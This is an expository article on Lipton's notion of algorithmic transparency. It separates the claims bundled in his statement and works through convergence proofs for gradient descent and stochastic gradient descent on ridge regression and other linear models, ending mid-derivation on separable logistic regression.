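# Algorithmic transparency: what can be proved about training linear models and deep networks

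## What algorithmic transparency means

In machine learning, algorithmic transparency means understanding the procedure that trains a model rather than the trained model itself. The term in this sense comes from Zachary Lipton, who illustrated it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) by contrasting linear models with deep neural networks. He wrote that one can prove in advance that training a linear model will reach a single solution on any dataset, but that nobody could give a similar guarantee for a deep network. Surveys and textbooks have since repeated the contrast, usually in a sentence or two, although it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

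### Models and how gradient descent trains them

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a patient's record, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the patient has diabetes. The measured quantities in the input are called features. In a linear model, the output depends on a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are the parameters. Linear regression returns this sum, while logistic regression uses an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability. A neural network stacks many weighted sums in layers, with a nonlinear function between layers. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

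Training needs examples with known answers. Given $n$ inputs $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the training loss is the model's average error on them:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the parameters, $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, and $\ell$ is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between prediction and answer. The loss surface (Lipton's "error surface") is $L$ plotted as height over the space of all parameter settings. A global minimiser is a setting where the surface is at its lowest height. The surface may also have stationary points, where the slope is zero in every direction, that are not global minimisers, such as the bottom of a shallow valley, a hilltop or a mountain pass.

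Gradient descent (GD) starts from some initial setting and repeats one small move:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it goes downhill. The number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the full gradient means going through every training example for each step, which is expensive when there are millions of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient from a small random sample $B_t$ of the examples:

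$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_{w_t}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Each step is cheaper and noisier. SGD and its relatives are the "heuristic optimization procedures" that Lipton had in mind for networks.

As a toy example, suppose a model forecasts the same noon temperature, $w$ degrees, for every day of the year, and its training data are three days that reached −6, 4 and 14 degrees. With squared error, the training loss is $(w-4)^2$ plus a constant, and the gradient is $2(w-4)$. From $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1, GD moves to 0.8, then to 1.44, and the remaining distance to 4 shrinks by a fifth at every step. With a step size of 1, the forecast alternates between 0 and 8 forever, so a poor choice of step size $\eta$ can make training fail even on a loss surface this simple.

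The purpose of lowering the training loss is to get a low error on examples that were not used in training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual routine: researchers evaluate the trained model on a separate test set, and if it does badly, they change the learning rate, the architecture or some other setting and train again. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on the training data and the expected error on new data from the same source. A model can have a small gap and still have a large error. The one-number forecaster is typically off by about eight degrees on its three training days. If those days were representative, it will be off by about as much on other days, so its gap will be close to zero even though its forecasts are useless.

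### Lipton's three levels

Lipton objected that papers called linear models interpretable and neural networks black boxes without saying what "interpretable" meant. He divided the ways of making sense of a model into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation extracts something useful from a model, such as a verbal justification, a visualisation or a similar past case, without necessarily revealing its mechanism. He distinguished three levels of transparency.

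Simulatability applies to the whole model. It means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. His example is a sparse linear model of the kind that lasso regression produces by setting many weights to exactly zero.

Decomposability means that each part of a model, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against accepting such meanings without question, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

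Algorithmic transparency applies to the training algorithm. The linear model is again the example, this time because of what one can prove about training it.

A model can be transparent at one level and not at another. No one can simulate a linear model with a million features, and one that runs on heavily processed features is hard to decompose, but mathematicians can still prove the same things about its training. Lipton thought that a compact neural network could be easier to understand as a whole than a huge linear model or an unwieldy list of rules. He concluded that the popular claim about linear models is false as a general statement but seems uncontroversial "with respect to algorithmic transparency". He also noted that linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to perform as well as networks, so choosing a linear model for its algorithmic transparency can mean giving up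 some decomposability.

### What the 2016 passage asserts

Lipton defines algorithmic transparency in seven sentences, without a theorem or a citation. He says that for linear models we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that "training will converge to a unique solution", even for datasets nobody has seen yet. He adds that this may give some confidence about automatic retraining on new data, which is a separate argument. He says modern deep learning lacks "this sort of algorithmic transparency" because, although its optimisation procedures are demonstrably powerful, we don't understand how they work and "cannot guarantee a priori that they will work on new problems".

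An unseen dataset is a new set of examples to train on, not a new patient for an already trained model to diagnose. The guarantee therefore has the form "for every dataset in a given class, training will end in a given way", and we can prove it before collecting any data. We still need the data to find out where training will end. In the temperature example, we know beforehand that GD with a small enough step will arrive at the average of the training temperatures, but we have to see the temperatures to learn that the average is 4.

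Lipton also holds the two kinds of model to different standards. He counts linear models as transparent because their training converges to a unique solution, and deep networks as not transparent because nobody can guarantee that they will "work", a word he does not define. It might mean that training converges, that it reaches a low training loss, or that the trained network predicts well. If it means the last of these, linear models have no such guarantee either, since a proof of convergence does not show that the solution predicts well. The strength of the contrast therefore depends largely on what "work" means.

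The passage refers to linear models without specifying a loss, a step size or any condition on the data, but the toy forecaster shows that the step size matters. Lipton presumably relied on the fact that the standard losses for linear models are convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so training has no false valleys to get stuck in.

He qualifies his verdict on networks with "at present", which limits it to what people could prove in 2016 and leaves room for later theorems. Stein and Raidl are more pessimistic. They argue that training a network is a complex dynamical system, full of feedback and sensitive to the initial weights and the training data. They also argue that some of the resulting opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how networks learn.

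The passage ends by remarking that humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency. This seems plainly right for the training algorithm, since no one can prove that a medical student's judgement will converge, let alone to a unique solution. The remark challenges anyone who would require transparency before using a machine in a job that people already do, though it doesn't show that transparency is worthless. Elsewhere in the paper, Lipton notes that some arguments against black boxes appear to rule out any model that could match human abilities on complex tasks. A year later, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) again granted that people are neither transparent nor decomposable, but insisted that they can explain their actions by drawing on what they know of the world, and that dismissing this wholesale "tramples on common sense".

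The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, kept both the passage and the remark about humans almost word for word. The main change is a small hedge, from "we understand" the error surface of a linear model to "you may understand" it.

### The broader idea of 2015

The idea of algorithmic transparency is a year older than the name, and it was broader at first. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an April 2015 essay for the data-science website KDnuggets, Lipton suggested that a model might count as interpretable if someone could reason about how it was chosen from all the models in its family. That person might understand the learning algorithm that created the model without fully knowing how the model works.

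He gave two possible meanings. One was being able to say conclusively whether the model was the best in its class. The other was having "some a priori understanding of the generalization properties of the model", that is, knowing in advance how far to trust it on new examples. The 2016 definition includes neither. It replaces the first with convergence and uniqueness, which are different properties, and the second with the more tentative remark about retraining.

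The 2015 essay is also more precise about the supposed advantage of linear models. Lipton wrote that their *optimization* properties are surely better understood, even for high-dimensional data, but he did not say the same of their generalisation. A reader with the 2015 idea in mind could easily take the 2016 passage as an assurance about how linear models perform on new data, which Lipton gave in neither text.

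### Five separate claims

Taken together, the two statements contain five claims:

- training converges;
- it reaches a global minimiser;
- the solution is unique;
- this is known before the data are seen;
- the result performs well on new data.

The temperature forecaster satisfies all of these except good performance, since its forecasts are too inaccurate to help someone decide whether to take a coat. With any step size between 0 and 1, GD converges to the unique global minimiser. This holds for every possible list of training temperatures, so we know it before seeing the data.

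After a small change to the model, the other claims no longer all hold. Suppose the model forecasts $w^2$ instead of $w$, still the same number for every day. Squaring a parameter is a crude stand-in for how a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. On the same three days, the training loss is now $(w^2-4)^2$ plus a constant, and its gradient is $4w(w^2-4)$. The surface has two equally deep valleys, at $w=2$ and $w=-2$, with a hump between them at $w=0$.

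If GD starts at exactly $w=0$, the gradient is zero, so the parameter never moves and the forecast stays at 0 degrees. Training has converged, but to the top of the hump, which shows that convergence does not imply a global minimiser.

With a small step size, GD instead goes to 2 if it starts at $w=1$ and to −2 if it starts at $w=-1$. Both are global minimisers, so GD can reach a global minimiser even when the solution is not unique. Both values of $w$ give a forecast of 4 degrees, so uniqueness depends on whether "the solution" means the parameters or the predictions, which Lipton does not specify. In a town where the noon temperature is always close to 4 degrees, both values would also forecast very well, so good performance on new data does not require a unique solution either.

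In a colder town, the training days might be −14, −4 and 6 degrees. Their average is −4, which no square can equal, so the two valleys merge into one at $w=0$ and the global minimiser is unique. But nobody could have guaranteed this for the model in advance, because the first town's data gave two global minimisers. Checking the surface after the data arrive may show that it is well behaved, which is useful, but Lipton's guarantee must hold for a whole class of datasets before anyone sees one of them.

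This shows that evidence for one claim cannot replace evidence for another, though people regularly use it that way. We can't infer from it how real networks behave, because they have millions of parameters or more and much stranger loss surfaces.

### Other uses of the phrase

In law and policy, "algorithmic transparency" usually means disclosure. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, summarise the demand as making the factors that determine an algorithm-based decision visible to legislators, operators, users and the other people it affects. *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (2024), a guide for developers, turns the policy requirement of transparency into concrete duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and documenting the model, the loss function, the optimisation method and the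 source of the training data.

Disclosure and Lipton's notion can each exist without the other. Mathematicians can prove the same things about how logistic regression trains even if a lender keeps its own logistic regression secret. A laboratory can publish its code, data and every optimiser setting, but publishing them does not prove that training converges.

Boche and colleagues give the policy demand a different mathematical form. They call an implementation of an algorithm transparent if running it on a given kind of computer does not alter the function it is supposed to compute. This is difficult because digital computers cannot store most real numbers exactly. A machine handles $\pi$, for example, through a procedure that produces increasingly accurate fractions. A transparent implementation's output depends only on the number, not on which sequence of fractions represents it. They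 prove that a function has a transparent implementation on a digital computer, idealised as a Turing machine, exactly when the function is computable in a strict sense, meaning that a machine can produce the output to any desired accuracy from good enough approximations to the input.

That condition does not involve training, and it can give a different result from Lipton's. For example, a linear classifier might answer "yes" when its weighted sum is zero or more and "no" otherwise. The jump at zero makes this function uncomputable in the strict sense, because no finite number of approximations can settle whether a sum that looks like zero is slightly below it. The classifier would fail the requirement of Boche and colleagues however well one understood its training. They present the requirement as a minimum for any transparent system, and do not claim that meeting it makes a network's decisions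 understandable.

Researchers in explainable AI adopted Lipton's three levels but changed their meaning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an influential survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (preprint 2019, journal 2020), defines algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand the process a model follows "to produce any given output from its input data". This definition describes prediction, yet the survey keeps Lipton's reason, the error surface of a linear model, and claims that understanding the surface lets the user understand how the model will act in every situation it may face. This doesn't follow, because the surface shows where training will end, while the trained model's response to a given input depends on its formula. Whether that response is any good is a separate question.

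Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. Algorithmic transparency is then the weakest level, and the only one met by models too complicated for anything except mathematical analysis. The nesting fails under Lipton's definition, because a person can work through a network of three or four units by hand without having any theorem about how it trains. The survey's classification of model types confirms that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are measuring something else. They say that support vector machines meet none of the three levels, although these classifiers have a convex standard training problem and should pass Lipton's test about as easily as linear regression does.

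The meaning of the term has continued to drift. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods, assigns each method a primary dimension of interpretability. It puts linear and logistic regression, Lipton's main example of algorithmic transparency, under decomposability, and puts naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency. K-nearest neighbours barely trains. It stores the examples and predicts by a vote among the closest ones, so there is no loss to minimise and no question of convergence. Christoph Molnar's textbook stays closer to the original meaning. In *Scope of Interpretability*, he describes "algorithm transparency" as knowledge of how an algorithm learns a model from data and what kinds of relationship it can learn, which requires no knowledge of the particular data or the finished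 model. He considers least squares, the standard method for linear regression, highly transparent and deep learning less so.

Stein and Raidl cite Lipton as a forerunner of what they call learning opacity, the failure to understand how a network's weights evolve during training. Their notion extends beyond guarantees to include how fast training converges, what type of minimum it reaches, and why networks sometimes fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. A researcher could make progress on all of these questions by experiment, without proving anything in advance.

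The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency differently. Her paper *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) separates functional transparency (knowing which algorithm a system carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code realises that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data). Each can be present without the others. Her example for run transparency is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the detector's memory and corrupt the data. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this corruption.

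Creel notes in a footnote that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one it produces. Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns only the first, while Creel's functional transparency covers both. They still disagree about networks. Creel holds that we know how a network's learning algorithm works, along with whatever formal guarantees exist, and that what remains opaque is how the learned weights produce a classification. Lipton says we don't understand how these learning algorithms work. Both can be right, because they have different kinds of knowledge in mind. Anyone can know SGD's one-line update rule, which is knowledge in Creel's sense, but Lipton was asking what training with that rule will produce on a dataset that does not exist yet.

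## What can be proved when the training loss is convex

Lipton's claim about linear models depends on convexity. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, and under one further condition the loss has exactly one minimiser. Both facts have short proofs.

### Convex, strongly convex and smooth losses

A training loss $L$ is convex if, for any two parameter settings $u$ and $v$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

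$$L\big((1-t)u+tv\big)\le(1-t)L(u)+tL(v)$$

When a loss is convex, the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss of the forecaster that predicts $w^2$ degrees is not convex. If we leave out the constant, this loss is 0 at both $w=-2$ and $w=2$, so the line between those points lies at height 0, but the loss at $w=0$ is 16.

Suppose $u$ is a local minimum of a convex loss, and some setting $v$ has a lower loss. By the convexity inequality, every point on the line segment from $u$ to $v$, except $u$ itself, then has a lower loss than $u$, including points as close to $u$ as we like. That contradicts $u$ being a local minimum, so $u$ is a global minimiser.

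For a loss with a gradient, convexity also means that the graph lies on or above each of its tangents:

$$L(v)\ge L(u)+\nabla L(u)\cdot(v-u)$$

If the gradient at $u$ is zero, this reduces to $L(v)\ge L(u)$ for every $v$. Every stationary point of a convex loss is therefore a global minimiser, so GD can't stop at a strict local maximum or a saddle point.

A convex function can have one minimiser, infinitely many, or none. A valley with a flat floor has infinitely many. The function $e^{-w}$ is convex but has none, because it keeps falling towards zero as $w$ grows and never reaches it.

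Strong convexity rules out both cases. A loss is strongly convex if, for some fixed $\mu>0$ and all $u$ and $v$,

$$L(v)\ge L(u)+\nabla L(u)\cdot(v-u)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|v-u\|^2$$

The graph now lies above a bowl of curvature $\mu$ that touches it at $u$, and not merely above a tangent. At a minimiser $w^*$ the gradient is zero, so

$$L(v)\ge L(w^*)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|v-w^*\|^2$$

A continuous, strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser, which Garrigos and Gower (2023) state as a lemma in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*. A minimiser exists because the loss lies above a quadratic bowl that eventually rises in every direction, so the loss can't keep falling forever. It is unique because every other setting of the parameters has a strictly higher loss. Strong convexity is sufficient for a unique minimiser but not necessary. For example, the function $w^4$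 has a single minimiser at zero, although it is too flat there to be strongly convex.

Smoothness limits the curvature from above. A loss is smooth with constant $\beta$ if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla L(u)-\nabla L(v)\|\le\beta\|u-v\|$$

It follows that the graph lies below a bowl of curvature $\beta$ that touches it at $u$:

$$L(v)\le L(u)+\nabla L(u)\cdot(v-u)+\frac{\beta}{2}\|v-u\|^2$$

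In *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, Weissmann (2026) draws the two bowls for the function $x^2$, whose curvature is 2 everywhere. At $x=1$, a shallow bowl of curvature 1 touches the function from below and a steep one of curvature 10 touches it from above. The upper bowl is lowest at $x=0.8$, which is where GD with step size $1/10$ moves from $x=1$. In general, a GD step of size $1/\beta$ goes to the bottom of the upper bowl. The true loss there is no higher than the bowl, so the step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla L(u)\|^2/(2\beta)$.

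If the loss has second derivatives, its Hessian (the matrix of those derivatives) determines all of these properties. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. They are never negative for a convex loss, at least $\mu$ for a strongly convex loss, and at most $\beta$ for a smooth convex loss.

### Ridge regression

Linear regression with squared error has the training loss

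$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

Its curvature along a direction $v$ of length one is

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v\cdot x_i)^2$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the loss is convex on every dataset. The sum is zero when $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every training example. Moving the weights along $v$ then changes none of the training predictions, so the loss is flat in that direction. Garrigos and Gower show that the loss is strongly convex if and only if every change to the weights alters at least one training prediction. Many datasets don't meet this condition, so we can't guarantee that plain linear regression has a unique solution on every dataset.

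Ridge regression repairs this by adding a penalty on the squared weights:

$$L_\lambda(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

The penalty adds $2\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, including the flat ones. The loss is therefore strongly convex with $\mu$ at least $2\lambda$, whatever the inputs and answers are. The developer chooses $\lambda$ before seeing any data, so this lower bound is known in advance. Here Lipton's claim holds exactly as he stated it: every dataset has one solution, and training with a suitable step size converges to it.

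Adding a ridge penalty also gives any other convex loss a single minimiser, including the loss used in logistic regression. Without a penalty, logistic regression may have no minimiser. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, recall that if a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, the weights produced by GD converge only in direction. With a ridge penalty, the weights converge to a single finite value.

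The penalty that makes the minimiser unique also changes which weights minimise the loss. The temperature forecaster's unpenalised loss was $(w-4)^2$ plus a constant, and adding the penalty moves the minimum from $4$ to $4/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.25$ the forecaster predicts 3.2 degrees, although 4 degrees fits the training days better. So "global minimiser" here means the minimiser of the penalised loss, which usually has a somewhat higher error on the training data than the best unpenalised weights.

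Uniqueness is also a property of the loss and does not depend on GD. Solving a system of linear equations gives the ridge solution, and any method that reaches the minimum arrives at the same weights. Whether GD reaches the minimum, and how quickly, must be proved separately.

### How fast gradient descent converges

Let $w^*$ be the minimiser of a loss that is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ and smooth with constant $\beta$. Expanding the square after one GD step gives

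$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\eta\,\nabla L(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)+\eta^2\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2$$

Strong convexity bounds the middle term, because the gradient must point away from the solution strongly enough:

$$\nabla L(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)\ge L(w_t)-L(w^*)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w_t-w^*\|^2$$

Smoothness bounds the last term. A step of size $1/\beta$ would lower the loss by at least $\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2/(2\beta)$, and the loss can't drop below $L(w^*)$, so

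$$\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\le 2\beta\big(L(w_t)-L(w^*)\big)$$

When we substitute both bounds and set $\eta=1/\beta$, the terms containing the loss cancel, leaving

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le\left(1-\frac{\mu}{\beta}\right)\|w_t-w^*\|^2$$

This is essentially the first of Garrigos and Gower's two proofs. Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining squared distance. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially.

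The ratio $\beta/\mu$, called the condition number, determines the speed. GD needs at most about 140 steps to reduce the squared distance to a millionth of its starting value when the condition number is 10, and about 14,000 when it is 1,000. GD is therefore guaranteed to converge in a long, narrow valley as well as in a round bowl, but it may take far longer in the valley.

The exact worst case took much longer to settle. *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent* (Kim, 2024) proves the smallest possible bound on how far the loss can still be above its minimum after a given number of steps, relative to the squared starting distance. Other researchers had conjectured this bound but hadn't proved it.

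### The step-size limit

A loss with two parameters shows what happens at different step sizes:

$$L(a,b)=\frac{1}{2}\left(a^2+10b^2\right)$$

The loss has curvature 1 along $a$, curvature 10 along $b$, and its minimum at $a=b=0$. GD multiplies $a$ by $1-\eta$ and $b$ by $1-10\eta$ at every step. The table gives the size of the error in each direction after 50 steps, as a fraction of the initial error.

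| Step size | Factor for $a$ | Factor for $b$ | Left in $a$ | Left in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 36% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2/11 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.001% | 100% |
| 0.21 | 0.79 | −1.1 | 0.001% | about 11,700% |

With a step size of 0.1, which is $1/\beta$, the error in the steep direction reaches zero after one step, while the shallow direction keeps 0.9 of its error at each step. At 0.2, the steep direction jumps from one side of the valley to the other forever. Above 0.2, the jumps grow and training diverges, unless $b$ starts at zero. The shallow direction alone would converge with any step size below 2, but both directions share one step size, so the steep direction limits it to below 0.2.

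For a general quadratic, GD multiplies the error along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1-\eta c$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so every step size must stay below

$$\frac{2}{\text{largest curvature}}$$

The temperature forecaster has curvature 2, so its step size had to stay below 1. Weissmann shows that on any smooth convex loss with a minimiser, not only quadratics, GD with a constant step size below $2/\beta$ brings the loss down to its minimum, though the guaranteed speed falls as the step size approaches that limit.

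The best constant step size for a quadratic is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures. In the example this is 2/11, and the error in both directions then shrinks to about 0.82 of its previous size at each step. *Convex Optimization* (2014) extends this choice to every smooth and strongly convex loss. However, calculating this step size requires both $\mu$ and $\beta$, and a developer who guesses them badly may exceed the step-size limit.

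### When the loss is only convex

Without strong convexity, the error need not fall by a fixed fraction per step. If a minimiser $w^*$ exists and the step size is at most $1/\beta$, Garrigos and Gower prove that

$$L(w_t)-L(w^*)\le\frac{\|w_0-w^*\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

The gap in the loss is then of order $1/t$, so a guarantee ten times as tight requires ten times as many steps. With strong convexity, the same improvement takes only a fixed number of extra steps. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) presents the theory as a sequence of such results, in which each additional assumption about the loss gives a faster guaranteed rate.

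The theorem guarantees that GD brings the training loss down to its minimum. If more than one setting of the weights gives that minimum, the theorem doesn't determine which one GD will end up at.

Lasso regression, Lipton's example of a model simple enough to work through by hand, needs a slightly different method. Its penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, so the loss is convex but has a kink, and therefore no gradient, wherever a weight is zero. Proximal gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step on the squared error, then handles the penalty separately. Garrigos and Gower list the same order of guarantee for it as for GD on a smooth convex loss. Unlike the ridge penalty, the lasso penalty doesn't guarantee a unique solution on every dataset, because it adds no curvature away from its kinks.

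### Stochastic gradient descent

Random sampling in SGD adds another source of error. Suppose the temperature forecaster has already reached the solution, 4 degrees, and each SGD step uses one of the three training days, drawn at random. With a step size of 0.1, drawing the 14-degree day moves the forecast to 6, and drawing the −6-degree day moves it to 2. SGD leaves the solution as soon as it draws either of these days, because their individual gradients are nonzero there even though the full gradient is zero.

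With a constant step size this never stops. The forecast ends up hovering around 4, typically about 2.7 degrees away. With a step size of 0.01 the typical distance falls to about 0.8 degrees, but getting close to 4 in the first place takes roughly ten times as long. Garrigos and Gower's general bound for strongly convex losses has the same two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t-w^*\|^2\le(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\|w_0-w^*\|^2+\frac{2\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

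Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the random draws, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary at the solution. The bound requires each example's loss to be convex and smooth, and the step size to be small enough for the steepest of them. The first part of the bound vanishes as training continues. The second is a noise floor, proportional to the step size, that further training does not remove. It disappears only if $\sigma^2$ is zero, meaning that one parameter setting minimises the loss on every example. The forecaster would be in that position if all three training days had reached 4 degrees.

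The usual remedy is to shrink the step size during training. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave their names to the standard conditions, which go back to their 1951 paper on stochastic approximation:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t^2<\infty$$

The step sizes must add up to infinity so that training can cover any distance to the solution. If they shrink too quickly, training stalls. With $\eta_t=0.1/t^2$, a forecast that starts at 0 would stop on average near 1.2 degrees, however long training continued. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum so that the accumulated noise stays limited and eventually dies out. A constant step size satisfies only the first condition.

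The choice $\eta_t=1/(2t)$ satisfies both, and for the forecaster it has a familiar meaning. The update becomes

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{1}{t}(w_t-y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the temperature of the day drawn at step $t$. This is just the running average of all the temperatures drawn so far. It converges to 4 for the same reason that the average of many dice rolls converges to 3.5, and its expected squared error after $T$ draws is $66.7/T$. The typical error is about 0.8 degrees after 100 draws and 0.08 degrees after 10,000. Each extra decimal place costs a hundred times as many steps, whereas GD with a step size of 0.1 needs about ten more.

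The forecaster's $1/T$ is the general rate for the expected squared distance on smooth, strongly convex losses, up to a logarithmic factor in Garrigos and Gower's version. For losses that are only convex, they obtain a slower rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. With a constant step size, their bound on the expected gap in the loss, measured at the average of all the parameter settings visited, is

$$\frac{\|w_0-w^*\|^2}{\eta T}+2\eta\sigma^2$$

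A larger step size reduces the first term and increases the second. If we know that training will last $T$ steps, the best compromise is a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes both terms shrink at that rate. Steps that shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$ during training do almost as well, even though their squares add up to infinity. The Robbins–Monro conditions are therefore not necessary for every kind of convergence. They typically appear in theorems showing that a single run converges with probability one, which is a stronger result than a small expected loss for an average of the settings visited.

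### Which of the five claims hold

For ridge regression trained by GD, these theorems prove four of the five claims: training converges, it reaches the global minimiser, the solution is unique, and we know all of this before seeing the data. SGD with suitably shrinking steps converges to the same solution, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

The fourth claim needs some care because the step-size limit depends on the largest curvature, which depends on the training inputs. No single step size works for every dataset, but a developer can fix a rule in advance for choosing one. One option is to compute $\beta$ from the inputs once they arrive and set $\eta=1/\beta$. Another is the Armijo rule, which Weissmann describes. It tries a step and keeps shortening it until the loss falls by enough, so the developer doesn't need to know $\beta$.

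If the developer also limits the size of the inputs, the guarantee can include a bound on the number of training steps needed. Suppose every input vector has length at most 1, which rescaling can ensure, and $\lambda=0.01$. Then the largest curvature is at most 2.02 and the smallest is at least 0.02, so the condition number is at most 101. About 1,400 steps of size 1/2.02 are then enough to reduce the squared distance to the solution to a millionth of its starting value. This guarantee is much stronger than Lipton's passage requires, and it holds for every dataset of this kind, whatever its size.

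A larger $\lambda$ would shorten the deadline further, but it would also pull the weights closer to zero. If $\lambda$ is huge, training is extremely fast and predictable, but the trained model predicts almost zero for everyone.

These proofs don't address the fifth claim, good performance on new data. Weissmann sets generalisation aside at the start of his notes as a separate question from training, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also separates generalisation from optimisation. The formulas for ridge regression show this separation, because the curvatures depend on the inputs $x_i$ and the penalty $\lambda$ but not on the answers $y_i$. If someone randomly shuffled the diagnoses among the patients in a medical dataset, GD would still converge to a unique solution at the same guaranteed rate, but the resulting model would be useless for diagnosing new patients.

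## Linear models for which the guarantee fails

Ridge regression trained by gradient descent satisfies Lipton's claim on every dataset, but Lipton made the claim about linear models in general. If a developer drops the penalty, takes larger steps or switches to another optimiser, training can end at different weights on different runs, never settle on any weights, cycle forever or move toward the worst weights available.

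### Duplicated features

Suppose a model estimates the temperature in a greenhouse from two thermometers that hang side by side. On every training day both thermometers read $x$ degrees, and the right answer is also $x$. With weights $a$ and $b$ the model predicts $(a+b)x$, so its training loss is

$$L(a,b)=c\,(a+b-1)^2$$

where $c$ is the average of $x^2$ over the training days. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 brings the loss to zero. The loss is convex, but its minimisers form a whole line.

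Both coordinates of the gradient equal $2c(a+b-1)$, so GD always changes $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, and $a-b$ stays constant. GD ends at $(0.5,0.5)$ if it starts at $(0,0)$, and at $(1.5,-0.5)$ if it starts at $(1,-1)$. Both models fit the training data perfectly, and they agree on any future day when the thermometers agree. But if the second thermometer is sitting in ice and reads 0 while the first correctly reads 20, the first model predicts 10 degrees and the second predicts 30.

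The same can happen in any unpenalised linear regression whose loss has a flat direction, which includes every model with more features than training examples. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

$$\nabla L(w)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

GD can therefore never change the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. If GD starts from zero, that part stays zero, and GD ends at a minimiser $w_0$ that is a combination of training inputs. Every other minimiser has the form $w_0+u$, with $u$ perpendicular to the inputs, and by Pythagoras its squared length is $\|w_0\|^2+\|u\|^2$. So GD from zero finds the shortest minimiser, called the minimum-norm solution. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) cites this as a known example of implicit bias, an algorithm's tendency to pick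 one solution among many that fit the training data equally well. From any other starting point, GD ends at the minimiser nearest to that point.

This makes a version of Lipton's claim true. For every dataset, GD from zero with a small enough step size converges to one predictable solution. But the algorithm and its starting point now determine which solution that is, since all the minimisers have the same loss. The solution also depends on the units of the features. If the second thermometer reports tenths of a degree, its readings are $10x$, and GD from zero ends at weights of $1/101$ and $10/101$. The second thermometer then supplies 99% of the prediction, although it carries the same information as before.

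### Separable data

Unpenalised logistic regression has no minimiser when a linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, but we can still work out what GD does. Suppose the training data consist of two patients, one with $x=1$ who has diabetes and one with $x=-1$ who does not. With a single weight $w$, both patients contribute the same amount to the loss:

$$L(w)=\log\left(1+e^{-w}\right)$$

A larger weight makes the model more confident in two correct answers, so every increase in $w$ lowers the loss. The GD update is

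$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\eta}{1+e^{w_t}}\approx w_t+\eta\,e^{-w_t}$$

where the approximation holds once $w_t$ is large. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

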